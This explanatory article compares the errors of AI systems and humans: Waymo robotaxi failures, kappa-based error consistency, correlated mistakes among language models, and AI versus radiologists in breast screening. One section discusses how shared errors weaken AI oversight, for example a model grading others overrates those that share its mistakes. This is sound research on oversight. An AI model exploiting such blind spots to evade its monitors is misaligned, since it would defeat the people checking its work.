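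Waiting cars also block other vehicles. Stanford CIS pointed to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Such a jam may be hard to clear if the system handles each car separately, because some have to move before others can. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three Waymo vehicles obstructed emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the power company that started the outage.

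Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's failure during the San Francisco outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Better driving software alone would not provide more assistants or a plan for emergencies. Waymo told the fleet to pull over and brought cars back to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reported, and then promised better emergency procedures and a software update that would let cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

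If the cars asked for confirmation less often, the queue would be shorter in the next blackout, but the software would make more decisions alone. In Austin, three weeks after the blackout, asking a person led to the wrong decision. How often the cars should ask depends on how often the assistant's answer corrects the car and how often it misleads the car, and neither rate can be determined from these two incidents.

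### Do human drivers do better?

Five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo car on 12 January. Human drivers commit this violation too, but the incident can't show whether they do so more often than Waymo's cars, because the NTSB chose it for the Waymo violation. A fair comparison needs the rate of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo's 19 violations in Austin by late November would be about one in 100 encounters if its cars had met 2,000 stopped buses by then, or about one in 1,000 if they had met 20,000.

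The cameras on Austin's buses photograph vehicles that fail to stop but not those that wait, so they do not show how often vehicles encounter a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its cars had done so. Waymo's Safety Board looked at rates of illegal passing by human drivers before it decided on the recall, but the company left those rates out of its filing. In a statement to FOX 7 Austin, quoted in *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo said it was "invested in demonstrating" better performance than human drivers around school buses, which is an aim and does not establish that the cars had reached it.

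Even if Waymo cars and human drivers made errors at the same rate, the errors would differ in kind. The fault that led to the recall made a car stop or slow for a bus and then move off too soon. Four of the drivers on 12 January passed the bus while the Waymo car waited, perhaps because they had not noticed the bus's signals or did not want to wait. A fine might deter an impatient driver but would do less to change one who was not looking, whereas the software fault needed an engineer to fix it.

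Waymo's claims about crashes are much stronger. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives the company's own figures in comparison with human drivers:

| Type of crash | Waymo's claimed reduction |
|---|---|
| Crashes that cause an injury | 80% |
| Crashes that cause a serious injury | 91% |
| Crashes involving pedestrians | 92% |

When the company announced the recall, its chief safety officer restated the last figure as 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The two versions agree, since one-twelfth is about 8%, but both come from the company, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

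Any such percentage depends on which human driving the fleet is compared with. Suppose that human drivers injure a pedestrian once per million miles on city streets and 0.2 times per million miles on freeways, where few people walk. If they drive the same number of miles on both, their average is 0.6. A driverless fleet that works only in cities and injures 0.5 pedestrians per million miles would have a rate 17% lower than the human average but 50% lower than that of human drivers on the same streets. The second comparison is fairer, and it also has to match other conditions, such as the time of day and the weather.

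Crash comparisons also depend on what gets reported. A driverless company can detect every scrape from its cars' sensors, whereas two people who dent a bumper may never tell the police. Comparing all of the company's contacts with only the human crashes in police records would make the cars look worse than they are. Crashes that cause injuries are more likely to be recorded, so comparisons of those are less affected. But serious injuries are rare, so a few more or fewer can change the percentage considerably. The result also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. The average for all drivers includes people who are drunk or exhausted, so a passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and a sober professional driver needs a stricter comparison.

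None of the school-bus violations covered by the recall would appear in these crash figures, because none ended in a collision. A fleet could injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do on ordinary trips and still be more dangerous beside a school bus, where a child may step into the road, because driving near school buses is too small a part of all driving to have much effect on the overall rate. Waymo cited its pedestrian record in response to the reports from Austin, but that record doesn't show how safely its cars drive around school buses, which was the school district's concern.

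## How can one measure whether two deciders make the same mistakes?

To measure how far two deciders make the same mistakes, researchers give both the same cases and record whether each decider gets each case right. Comparing their accuracy is not enough, because two equally accurate deciders may share all of their errors or none. A single incident is not enough either. When four drivers in Austin passed a stopped school bus while a Waymo car waited, the drivers made a mistake that the car didn't, but one case can't show how far the mistakes of people and software overlap in general.

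### Error consistency

Suppose that a doctor is right on 90% of cases and a program on 80%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of cases and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. Accuracy alone would therefore make them agree, in the sense of being right together or wrong together, on 74% of cases. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two accuracies:

expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

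If they actually agree on 80% of cases, the excess is 6 points out of a possible 26. Error consistency is this fraction, a statistic known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.23

A kappa of 1 means the two are right and wrong on exactly the same cases, and 0 means they share no more errors than their accuracies would produce by chance. A negative value means they tend to fail on different cases. The table shows the kappa values the doctor and the program could have on 100 cases with their accuracies unchanged.

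| Both wrong | Both right | Observed agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70% | −0.15 |
| 2 | 72 | 74% | 0 |
| 5 | 75 | 80% | 0.23 |
| 10 | 80 | 90% | 0.62 |

In the last row, the program is wrong on all ten cases the doctor gets wrong, but kappa stays well below 1 because the program is also wrong on ten others. Only equally accurate deciders can reach 1, so a low value may partly reflect a difference in accuracy.

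### Giving the same wrong answer

Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ. Misclassification agreement measures how closely the wrong answers match by applying the same formula to the deciders' answers, using only the cases that both got wrong.

Suppose a person and a program both misidentify the same 50 photographs, and give the same wrong label for 20 of them, or 40%. If each spread its wrong answers evenly over ten labels regardless of the picture, they would match 10% of the time by chance. Misclassification agreement is then (0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.33. Real deciders favour some labels, so researchers calculate the chance figure from how often each decider used each label.

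The two measures can give different results. In a study of object recognition, Xu and colleagues found that people shown very low-contrast images largely agreed on which ones they could recognize. But when two people both got an image wrong, they seldom chose the same label.

### Why agreement between people is the yardstick

A program's kappa with people should be compared with the kappa between two people who judged the same cases. People don't reach a kappa of 1 with each other, so a program can make humanlike errors without reaching 1 either. If two people score 0.5 with each other and a program scores 0.4 with each of them, the program's errors match each person's nearly as closely as the two people's errors match each other.

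Some researchers instead use a rule to decide which errors are unlike a person's. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, classify mistaking a cat for a dog, or a malignant skin lesion for a benign one, as a "non-human" error. By that rule, a classifier made 1,843 non-human errors on 18,500 pictures of cats and dogs. The researchers collected no human answers to the same pictures, and they accept that people may make some of the skin-lesion errors. The rule is useful for identifying harmful or embarrassing mistakes, but it cannot show that people would have avoided them.

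Xu and colleagues' study, from March 2026, did compare models with people. It used existing data in which people sorted pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as cats and trucks. The pictures had been through 14 kinds of treatment, including blurring, added noise and reduced contrast. A given amount of blur is hard to equate with a given amount of noise, so Xu and colleagues put them all on one scale according to how much each reduced human accuracy. They converted each accuracy *a* to its logit, ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), and calculated:

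difficulty score = (mean logit with distortion − mean logit without) / standard deviation without

For example, suppose that people are about 90% accurate on clear pictures, a logit of 2.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Any distortion that cuts their accuracy to 50%, a logit of zero, scores (0 − 2.2) / 0.3 = −7.3, whatever it looks like.

The pictures fell into four groups by score, from those about as easy as the originals to those that people identified no better than chance. Xu and colleagues left out the hardest group, because guesses have no pattern to compare. For 31 models, they divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another, averaging error consistency and misclassification agreement.

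The models were convolutional networks, vision transformers, and vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. Under mild distortion, vision-language models and convolutional networks made errors more like people's than vision transformers did, although the transformers were usually more accurate than convolutional networks on clear pictures. Under severe distortion, vision-language models and vision transformers made errors more like people's than convolutional networks did. With strong blur or noise, the error consistency between convolutional networks and people was almost zero.

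Overall, no model agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other. The gap was mostly in which pictures the models and people got wrong. Under mild distortion, several models came close to the human level of misclassification agreement, so when a person and a model both got a picture wrong, they often chose the same wrong label. The human level is somewhat uncertain, because only four people saw the pictures at each level of each distortion, which gives six pairs to compare. The results are also weak evidence of how a radiologist's errors compare with a program's, because the task was to identify everyday objects.

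### How the choice of cases affects the result

Easy cases produce too few errors for a reliable comparison. If two deciders each get 98 of 100 cases right, their error consistency is −0.02 when they share no errors, 0.49 when they share one and 1 when they share both. A single case can change the conclusion from "unrelated" to "fairly similar". Harder cases supply more errors, but the result may not hold for easy cases.

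A mixture of easy and hard cases raises kappa even if two deciders' errors are otherwise unrelated. Suppose both are always right on the easy half of a test, and each is right on 60% of the hard half, with unrelated errors. Their kappa is zero on the hard half but 0.25 on the whole test, because all their errors fall in the same half. Xu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by calculating agreement separately for each level of each distortion.

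Wrong reference answers have a similar effect, because two deciders who both give the right answer to such a question are counted as making the same mistake. Suppose two deciders each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, with unrelated errors, but 5% of the reference answers are wrong. Their measured error consistency would be about 0.25 instead of zero.

### Do language models share their mistakes?

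Kim and colleagues compared pairs of models on two leaderboards. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time among the 71 models on the first leaderboard and 42% of the time among the 349 on the second. Most questions on the second had ten options, however, so random choices among the wrong ones would have matched only 13% of the time. Correcting for chance as kappa does gives similar values, 0.40 and 0.34. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection between them.

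More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion, according to Kim and colleagues. Its measure also takes account of the probability that each model gives to each answer. Models may be converging as they improve, but wrong reference answers could produce part of the same pattern. If 2% of a test's reference answers are wrong, they account for about 7% of the errors of a model that scores 70% and up to 40% of the errors of one that scores 95%. Accurate models would tend to agree on those questions because they give the correct answer, which the test marks as wrong.

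Some questions also have one especially tempting wrong option, which can lead even dissimilar models to the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to separate this effect from a similarity between two particular models. Each model answers every question five times, because its answer can vary between attempts, and this gives 25 pairings per question for any two models. The measure is the share of pairings with the same wrong answer, among those in which at least one model was wrong. The other models in the study provide the baseline. If their wrong answers to a question usually match too, a match between these two is weaker evidence that the two are especially similar.

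A vote among models helps less when the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models can outvote a better one, which would explain part of that gap. But if errors were independent, 15 models that were each right 75% of the time would produce a correct majority on about 98% of questions.

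Shared mistakes also make one model a poor check on another. When Kim and colleagues used a model's own answers to grade other models, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It therefore overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company.

For numerical forecasts, researchers measure the correlation between errors, which is high when two forecasters are too high and too low on the same questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* contrasts the average of 0.77 between models from three companies with the 0.1 to 0.3 that is typical among human forecasters. Leaving out questions whose answers the models might have seen in training did not lower the average. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate, their errors average zero and every pair's errors correlate at *r*, then:

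squared error of their average / squared error of one = *r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*

For three forecasters, this is 0.85 when *r* is 0.77 and 0.47 when *r* is 0.2, so averaging three such models would remove 15% of the squared error, and averaging three such people would remove 53%. However, the human range comes from earlier research on other questions, and the correlation between forecasters' errors depends on the questions. For example, two forecasters who say 50% to everything because neither can predict the outcomes will have identical errors.

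### Do people and models share fewer mistakes than two models do?

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) compared the two kinds of pair on the same questions. Its 3,957 items resemble the work of overseeing AI systems. Some involve judging whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, and others whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The human answers came from 416 paid workers in the AI-task pool of Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. The workers were not experts in the subjects. Three of them answered each item separately, and their most common answer counted as the committee's.

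The committees were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. On the 3,163 items set aside for testing, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. When accuracies are this close, the correlation is nearly equal to error consistency. People and models therefore shared many errors, but the two models shared more with each other.

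That result does not show that people had different knowledge from the models. Careless or random answers also lower the correlation, because they produce errors on different items from the model's. The correlation between two separate committees would help to distinguish these two explanations, as agreement between people did for the distorted pictures.

The choice of items also matters. Shi and colleagues kept only sets of questions on which a model scored below 70% in a preliminary test, because combining two deciders cannot add much when either is nearly always right. The results therefore don't describe oversight tasks in general. Shi and colleagues also required at least 90% of the reference answers to be correct, so up to 10% could be wrong, and they found some doubtful cases. In one, the reference answer was that a robot should refuse to slice a potato without guidance.

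People and models can also share nearly all their errors. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The errors correlated at 0.22 for forecasts of social science experiment results and at 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. The second figure warrants caution because the human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514, about twice what a person would get on yes-or-no questions by always saying 50%.

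### What combining two deciders can gain

Complementarity is the gain available from combining two deciders. Researchers usually express it as the accuracy of an oracle, an imaginary judge who always knows which of the two to trust. Shi and colleagues' results for committees and Sonnet illustrate this measure.

| Outcome | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% |
| Only the committee right | 12.7% |
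| Only Sonnet right | 15.5% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% |

An oracle would fail only when both deciders are wrong, so it would score 78.0%, 12.7 points more than Sonnet alone. A real procedure has to choose without knowing the answer. Its choice matters only for the 28.2% of items in the middle two rows, where exactly one decider is right, and always trusting Sonnet gets 55% of those right. Choosing by coin toss would score 63.9% overall, less than Sonnet alone. A procedure that chose correctly on 70% of those items would score 69.5%, about a third of the oracle's gain over Sonnet.

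Shi and colleagues tested procedures that mostly relied on how confident the AI and the humans were, in 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and type of human answer. Even when they chose the best procedure for each combination after seeing the test results, it scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two alone. Confidence was too weak a guide, since Sonnet's stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 73% of the time, and agreement among raters did so about 64% of the time. On 39 items about unsafe robot tasks, the committee was right but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts, so a procedure that treated consistency as confidence kept Sonnet's answer.

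Oracle scores also give credit for lucky guesses. If every item had been a yes-or-no question, pairing Sonnet with coin flips instead of a committee would have produced an oracle score of 82.7%, because the flips would be right on half of Sonnet's errors. The problem grows with the number of deciders. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that at least one of its 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, and describes this as the group knowing the answer. If 15 people guessed at random on questions with four options, at least one of them would be right 98.7% of the time.

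The gain can shrink further once people see the model's advice. Shi and colleagues showed some raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet. On items that Sonnet got wrong, committees of these raters were 20.6% accurate, compared with 36.7% for committees without help. On items that Sonnet got right, the committees with advice were 7.3 percentage points more accurate than those without, and overall accuracy hardly differed. The raters may not have been assigned at random, so other differences between the groups could have contributed to these results.

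Byun and Wilder worked out when a person can be sure of benefiting from an AI forecast without knowing exactly how good it is. They treat each forecast as the truth plus an error, and show that a guaranteed gain is possible only if:

γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is error)

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two errors, meaning how strongly they rise and fall together, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI forecast and the truth. If δ is 0.5 and error makes up 60% of the variation in a poor forecaster's judgements, γ must be below 0.3 for the AI forecast to help. If error makes up 20% of the variation in an expert's judgements, γ must be below 0.1, so the limit on shared error is stricter for better forecasters. If the errors tend to go in opposite directions, any AI forecast with a dependable relation to the truth can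 help.

Byun and Wilder tried to produce such errors by telling the model to reason against the obvious view. On ForecastBench, this lowered the correlation from 0.96 to 0.50, but combining the model's forecasts with the statistically corrected human forecasts barely improved on the latter alone. For the social science experiments, the correlation fell from 0.22 to −0.34, and the combination had about 6% less squared error than the corrected human forecasts alone. The gain was small because the human forecasts were already much more accurate than the model's.

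## Do AI systems and doctors miss different patients?

Breast screening allows a closer comparison of AI systems and doctors than most of medicine, because many of the cancers that doctors miss are found later. A woman whose mammogram looks normal doesn't have a biopsy, so nobody knows at first whether the reading was right. If she finds a lump a year later, researchers can check whether the tumour was visible in the old images and see how an AI system scores them.

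Most European countries use double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In Norway, which invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years, each radiologist scores each breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either radiologist gives a score of 2 or more, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one is due. It may have been clearly visible on the mammogram, too faint to see, or not there yet.

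AI systems give each examination a risk score, and many also mark suspicious places on the image. The score that triggers a recall partly determines how many cancers a system misses.

### How many misses do they share?

*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial system called Vara on Norwegian mammograms taken between 2004 and 2021. Radiologists had found 5,977 cancers at screening, and another 1,812 were interval cancers. The radiologists had recalled 3.2% of the women, so the fairest comparison is with the 3% of examinations that the system scored highest.

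A second comparison comes from South Korea. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covers 454 cancers in women who had already had cancer in the other breast. Doctors there often use ultrasound alongside mammography, so the study includes 211 cancers that radiologists did not detect on the mammogram. The table sorts both sets of cancers by who found them, and its last row gives the error consistency calculated from these counts.

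| | Norway | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Both found it | 4,871 (63%) | 205 (45%) |
| Only radiologists | 1,106 (14%) | 38 (8%) |
| Only the AI system | 344 (4%) | 66 (15%) |
| Neither | 1,468 (19%) | 145 (32%) |
| Error consistency | 0.55 | 0.54 |

AI and radiologists missed the same 1,468 cancers in the Norwegian data and the same 145 in the Korean data. If their errors had been unrelated, those numbers would have been about 600 and 85. The Norwegian system missed 81% of the cancers that the radiologists had missed, but only 19% of those they had found.

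Part of this overlap arises because some interval cancers were not visible at screening, so both the radiologists and the AI system were bound to miss them. A mixture of easy and impossible cases raises error consistency in any test, however well either reads an image. The Norwegian records also favour the radiologists. Women they recalled had further tests that showed whether they had cancer, but if only the AI system would have recalled a woman, her cancer counts only if it was diagnosed within two years. Otherwise, a correct warning is counted as a false alarm.

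Even so, the radiologists and the AI each caught some cancers that the other missed. Someone who always knew which to trust would have found 81% of the Norwegian cancers, compared with 77% for the radiologists alone. They would have found 68% of the Korean cancers, compared with 60% for the AI system alone.

To judge whether an error consistency of 0.55 is high, we need to know how often two radiologists make the same errors on the same images, which neither the Norwegian nor the Korean figures show. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to making that comparison. In the study, five radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, and four other radiologists then did a second reading with the first results in hand. The second reader agreed with the first in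 92.8% of cases when the first was a radiologist and in 80.3% when it was the AI system. But the second readers could see the first reader's marks, so their opinions were not independent. The AI system also raised more false alarms than the radiologists did, and lower accuracy alone would reduce agreement.

In the Norwegian data, the system and the radiologists sometimes disagreed sharply. Dismissing the 70% of examinations that the system rated least suspicious would have missed 107 cancers that radiologists had found. In 12 of these, both radiologists had independently seen reason for concern, giving a score of 3 or more. More often the radiologists had been unsure too, and in 40 of the 107, one had scored the breast as negative and the other as probably benign. The system also placed 344 interval cancers among the 3% of examinations it rated most suspicious, and both radiologists had scored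 226 of those as negative.

Using the system to catch such misses would create extra work. Hovda and colleagues calculated that sending the examinations with the top 1% of scores to the consensus meeting would raise the share of examinations discussed there from 8.8% to 9.2%. That is about 4,000 more discussions over the whole period, including 96 about women with interval cancers that neither radiologist had flagged. Radiologists would have to discuss about 40 extra examinations for each such cancer, and they might still dismiss it.

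### What kinds of cancer does each miss?

A cancer that an AI system catches and a radiologist misses, or the reverse, may show what is hard for each to detect. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial system made by Lunit on 1,829 examinations that 39 radiologists had read for earlier studies. They found 26 such cancers: 15 that the system missed and at least one radiologist caught, and 11 that the system caught and at least one radiologist missed. Fourteen radiologists then described all 26 without knowing whether the system or a radiologist had missed each one, and another radiologist measured them.

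| | Missed by AI (15) | Missed by a radiologist (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Median size | 9 mm | 21 mm |
| Ratings of "no visible lesion" | 29.0% | 15.6% |
| Ratings that reported suspicious calcifications | 13.8% | 28.6% |
| Ratings of "very likely" malignant | 19.5% | 32.5% |

Calcifications are specks of calcium that are usually harmless but can be a sign of cancer. Masses made up about two-fifths of the ratings in both groups. Van Winkel and colleagues suggest that the radiologists mostly overlooked the cancers they missed, whereas the AI system detected something but scored it too low, sometimes only just below the threshold. If so, lowering the threshold would catch some of the cancers the system missed but would also cause more false alarms. Finding the tumours the radiologists overlooked would require a second look at the images.

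The sample is too small to establish most of this. The differences in suspicious calcifications and in "very likely" ratings were not statistically significant, and ten of the 11 cancers in the right-hand column came from one centre, in Padua. "Missed by a radiologist" is also imprecise, since several other radiologists may have caught the same cancer. The 14 radiologists hardly agreed on how suspicious those 11 cancers looked, with a kappa of 0.05. The difference in size was significant, with a *p*-value of 0.0014, but the calculation pooled measurements from the two X-ray views of each breast. Two views of the same tumour are not independent, so the uncertainty is greater than the *p*-value suggests.

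Two other studies support the finding about size. The eight cancers that the AI system missed in Sossavi and colleagues' study averaged 10.4 mm, compared with 15.7 mm for all 95 cancers and 16.2 mm for the 15 that at least one radiologist missed. These counts are only rough support, because the system's reported sensitivity of 83.6% would mean about 16 misses, not eight. In Norway, the invasive cancers that radiologists found but the system placed in its bottom 70% had a median diameter of 10 mm, compared with 13 mm for those in its top 3%. The three studies used products from three different companies, so the cancers that such systems miss but a doctor sees probably tend to be small.

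The Norwegian data also support the finding about calcifications. Radiologists found some invasive cancers that the system put in its bottom 70%. Of those with recorded features, only one in 83 appeared as calcifications alone, compared with 13.4% of the interval cancers that the system put in its top 3%. AI systems seem to overlook calcifications less often than radiologists do, but this may be because they flag calcifications more readily, whether or not there is cancer. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, 45% of the system's 304 false marks were on calcifications.

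No such pattern holds for asymmetries, areas where one breast looks denser than the other. They were the most common feature of the cancers in the Norwegian system's bottom 70%, appearing in 35% of them. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, the AI system missed none of the seven cancers of this type, and at least one radiologist missed four. The difference may come from the products or from the small samples. Either way, a hospital can't assume that two systems have the same weaknesses.

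Two members of Sossavi's team also examined the tissue inside each false mark. In 92% of cases, they found a feature that might have triggered the mark, such as a harmless mass or a dense area. Radiologists also have to consider such features and sometimes misjudge them. The other 23 marks were on what looked like normal breast tissue. These are the closest to what Rathkopf and Heinrichs call strange errors, because a doctor would see no reason for concern there.

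### A high score for the wrong place

An AI system can give a cancer a high score because of something harmless elsewhere in the breast. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) checked for this in 46 interval cancers from Bergen, Norway. The women had been screened with tomosynthesis, which produces images of thin slices through the breast. Three radiologists who knew where each tumour had been found judged whether it had been visible on the screening images. The researchers then ran the AI system Transpara on the images and compared its marks with each tumour's location.

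| What the radiologists saw in hindsight | Cancers | AI marked the right place |
|---|---|---|
| An obvious finding | 8 | 5 |
| A subtle but significant sign | 10 | 5 |
| A non-specific sign | 9 | 5 |
| Nothing that warranted a recall | 19 | 1 |

The system gave 27 of the 46 cancers an intermediate or high score, but marked the wrong place in 11 of those 27. Its detection rate was therefore 59% judged by score alone, but 35% if it also had to mark the right place. A woman recalled because of a wrong mark might still have her tumour found by chance, but she might also be falsely reassured when the marked spot proved harmless.

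The system correctly located ten of the 18 cancers in the first two rows and six of the 28 in the last two. It mostly found tumours that radiologists could also see once they knew where to look. Hindsight probably made some of those tumours seem more obvious than they had been. The results also vary with the technology. In an earlier study of ordinary mammograms, which Moshina and colleagues cite, an older version of Transpara gave its highest score to 120 interval cancers. It correctly marked 37 cancers that radiologists could not see even in hindsight.

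Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, reduced hindsight bias by mixing 90 normal screening images with those of Swiss women who had interval cancers. Three radiologists read the images without knowing where any tumour was. They would have investigated 37 of the 119 interval cancers that the AI system, made by iCAD, could also process. The system gave a score of 50 or more out of 100 to 51.4% of these 37 and to 13.4% of the other 82.

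Subelack and colleagues conclude that the system can identify risk even in some images where radiologists saw nothing. There is reason to doubt this, because 13.4% of the women without breast cancer in their comparison group also scored 50 or more. That rate is at least as high as the rate among the 82 cancers that radiologists could not see. The study also used only scores for whole examinations, so some high scores may have been for somewhere other than the cancer.

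The Swiss records also show at which step doctors missed the 37 cancers that looked suspicious on review. Fourteen had not reached a consensus meeting. Doctors had discussed another eight at a meeting and decided against further tests. The other 15 had gone on to further tests, in some cases including a biopsy, but these did not find the cancer. An AI mark might have helped with the first 14, but for the other 23 it would only have repeated a suspicion that doctors already had.

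Doctors also recall women because of the wrong spot on a mammogram. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared Lunit's system with 1,258 people who read mammograms for Britain's National Health Service, using deliberately difficult test cases. (Lunit funded the research but had no part in producing the article.) The study scored the readers and the system first on whether they recalled the breast with the cancer, then on whether they had also marked the tumour.

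| | Right breast | Right place |
|---|---|---|
| Average reader | 87.5% | 83.2% |
| AI system | 88.7% | 87.5% |

The average reader's measured performance fell more than the AI system's when a detection counted only if its location was right. Researchers who check the location of an AI system's marks but credit doctors for any recall will make the system look worse by comparison.

### Clips and scars

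Errors with a clear cause are easier to compare than overall rates. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026) studied 24,427 screening mammograms taken at an American hospital that had begun using the AI tool Transpara (*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*). About a tenth of the women had had breast surgery, and another tenth had a biopsy clip, a small marker that doctors leave in the breast to show where they took a sample.

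| | Neither | Earlier surgery | Biopsy clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women without cancer who got the highest risk rating | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| Women with the highest rating who had cancer | 13.6% | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| Cancers rated intermediate or high | 92.1% | 90.5% | 90.0% |

Earlier surgery or a clip roughly doubled the system's rate of false alarms. The system caught about the same share of cancers in women with earlier surgery, women with a clip and women with neither, though the first two groups had only 41 cancers between them. Ambinder and colleagues show examples of what the system marked, including a metal clip, a gel clip and a surgical scar that had not changed since earlier images. A radiologist who knows that a woman has a clip has little reason to suspect cancer in it, so removing the clip from the image would correct the system's error without affecting the radiologist's errors.

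Scars can mislead radiologists too, because surgery distorts the surrounding tissue in ways that resemble cancer. The study gives no false-alarm rate for radiologists in the same three groups, so their rate may also have risen. But the doctor has the patient's history and her earlier mammograms. Ambinder and colleagues suggest that developers could train their systems on more such patients or have them compare new images with old ones. This difference may therefore not last.

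The American radiologists saw the system's marks while they read, so the marks also affected which cancers they missed. Eighteen interval cancers followed, and the system had marked the right place in only three, a much lower share than in Bergen. The share was lower partly because a cancer was not counted as a miss if the system marked it and the radiologist agreed, which left mostly cancers the system could not help with. The three correct marks had only intermediate scores. More than a third of women without cancer or any earlier procedure scored at least that high, so a radiologist could not recall everyone with such a mark. Ambinder and colleagues argue that studies of old images overstate the benefit of AI because they assume that a correct mark would have led to a recall.

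### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial tested AI in a working breast cancer screening programme. According to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), one of the trial's own papers, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or reading with AI support between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the AI system Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the scores and Transpara's marks on the more suspicious images.

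*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. The first row of the table shows the 2025 results as reported in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

| | With AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
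| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading to do. The trial's main aim was to show that this reduction did not raise the interval cancer rate by 20% or more. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate with double reading (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The top of that range is below 1.20, so the trial met its aim, but the range also includes 1, the value for no difference. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases" based on 82 interval cancers against 93, a gap that chance could easily produce.

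Sensitivity in the AI group was 80.5% (6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55)). The rise was statistically significant and came mostly from cancers found at screening. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than double reading, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared in the next two years. Since the two groups should have started with similar numbers of cancers, double reading presumably missed about 1.2 per 1,000 that had still not surfaced after two years. Some would appear at a later screening, when they might be harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. The European panel favours the explanation that they would have appeared later, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but only longer follow-up can show how many of these women benefited from an earlier diagnosis.

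### Whose errors did the trial measure?

The trial measured the errors of radiologists who had AI support, which are different from the errors of the AI system. Suppose there are 100 cancers in the AI group and the radiologists find 80. The system may have flagged all 80 and missed 20, or it may have flagged only 60 and missed 40, with the radiologists finding the other 20 without its help. The trial's result would be the same in both cases.

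The results also don't show the system's false alarms. Specificity was equal in the two groups because a radiologist made every decision to recall a woman and could ignore the system's marks. At the American hospital, the system rated about 36% of women who had neither cancer nor an earlier procedure as at least intermediate risk, and a programme that recalled them all would be unworkable.

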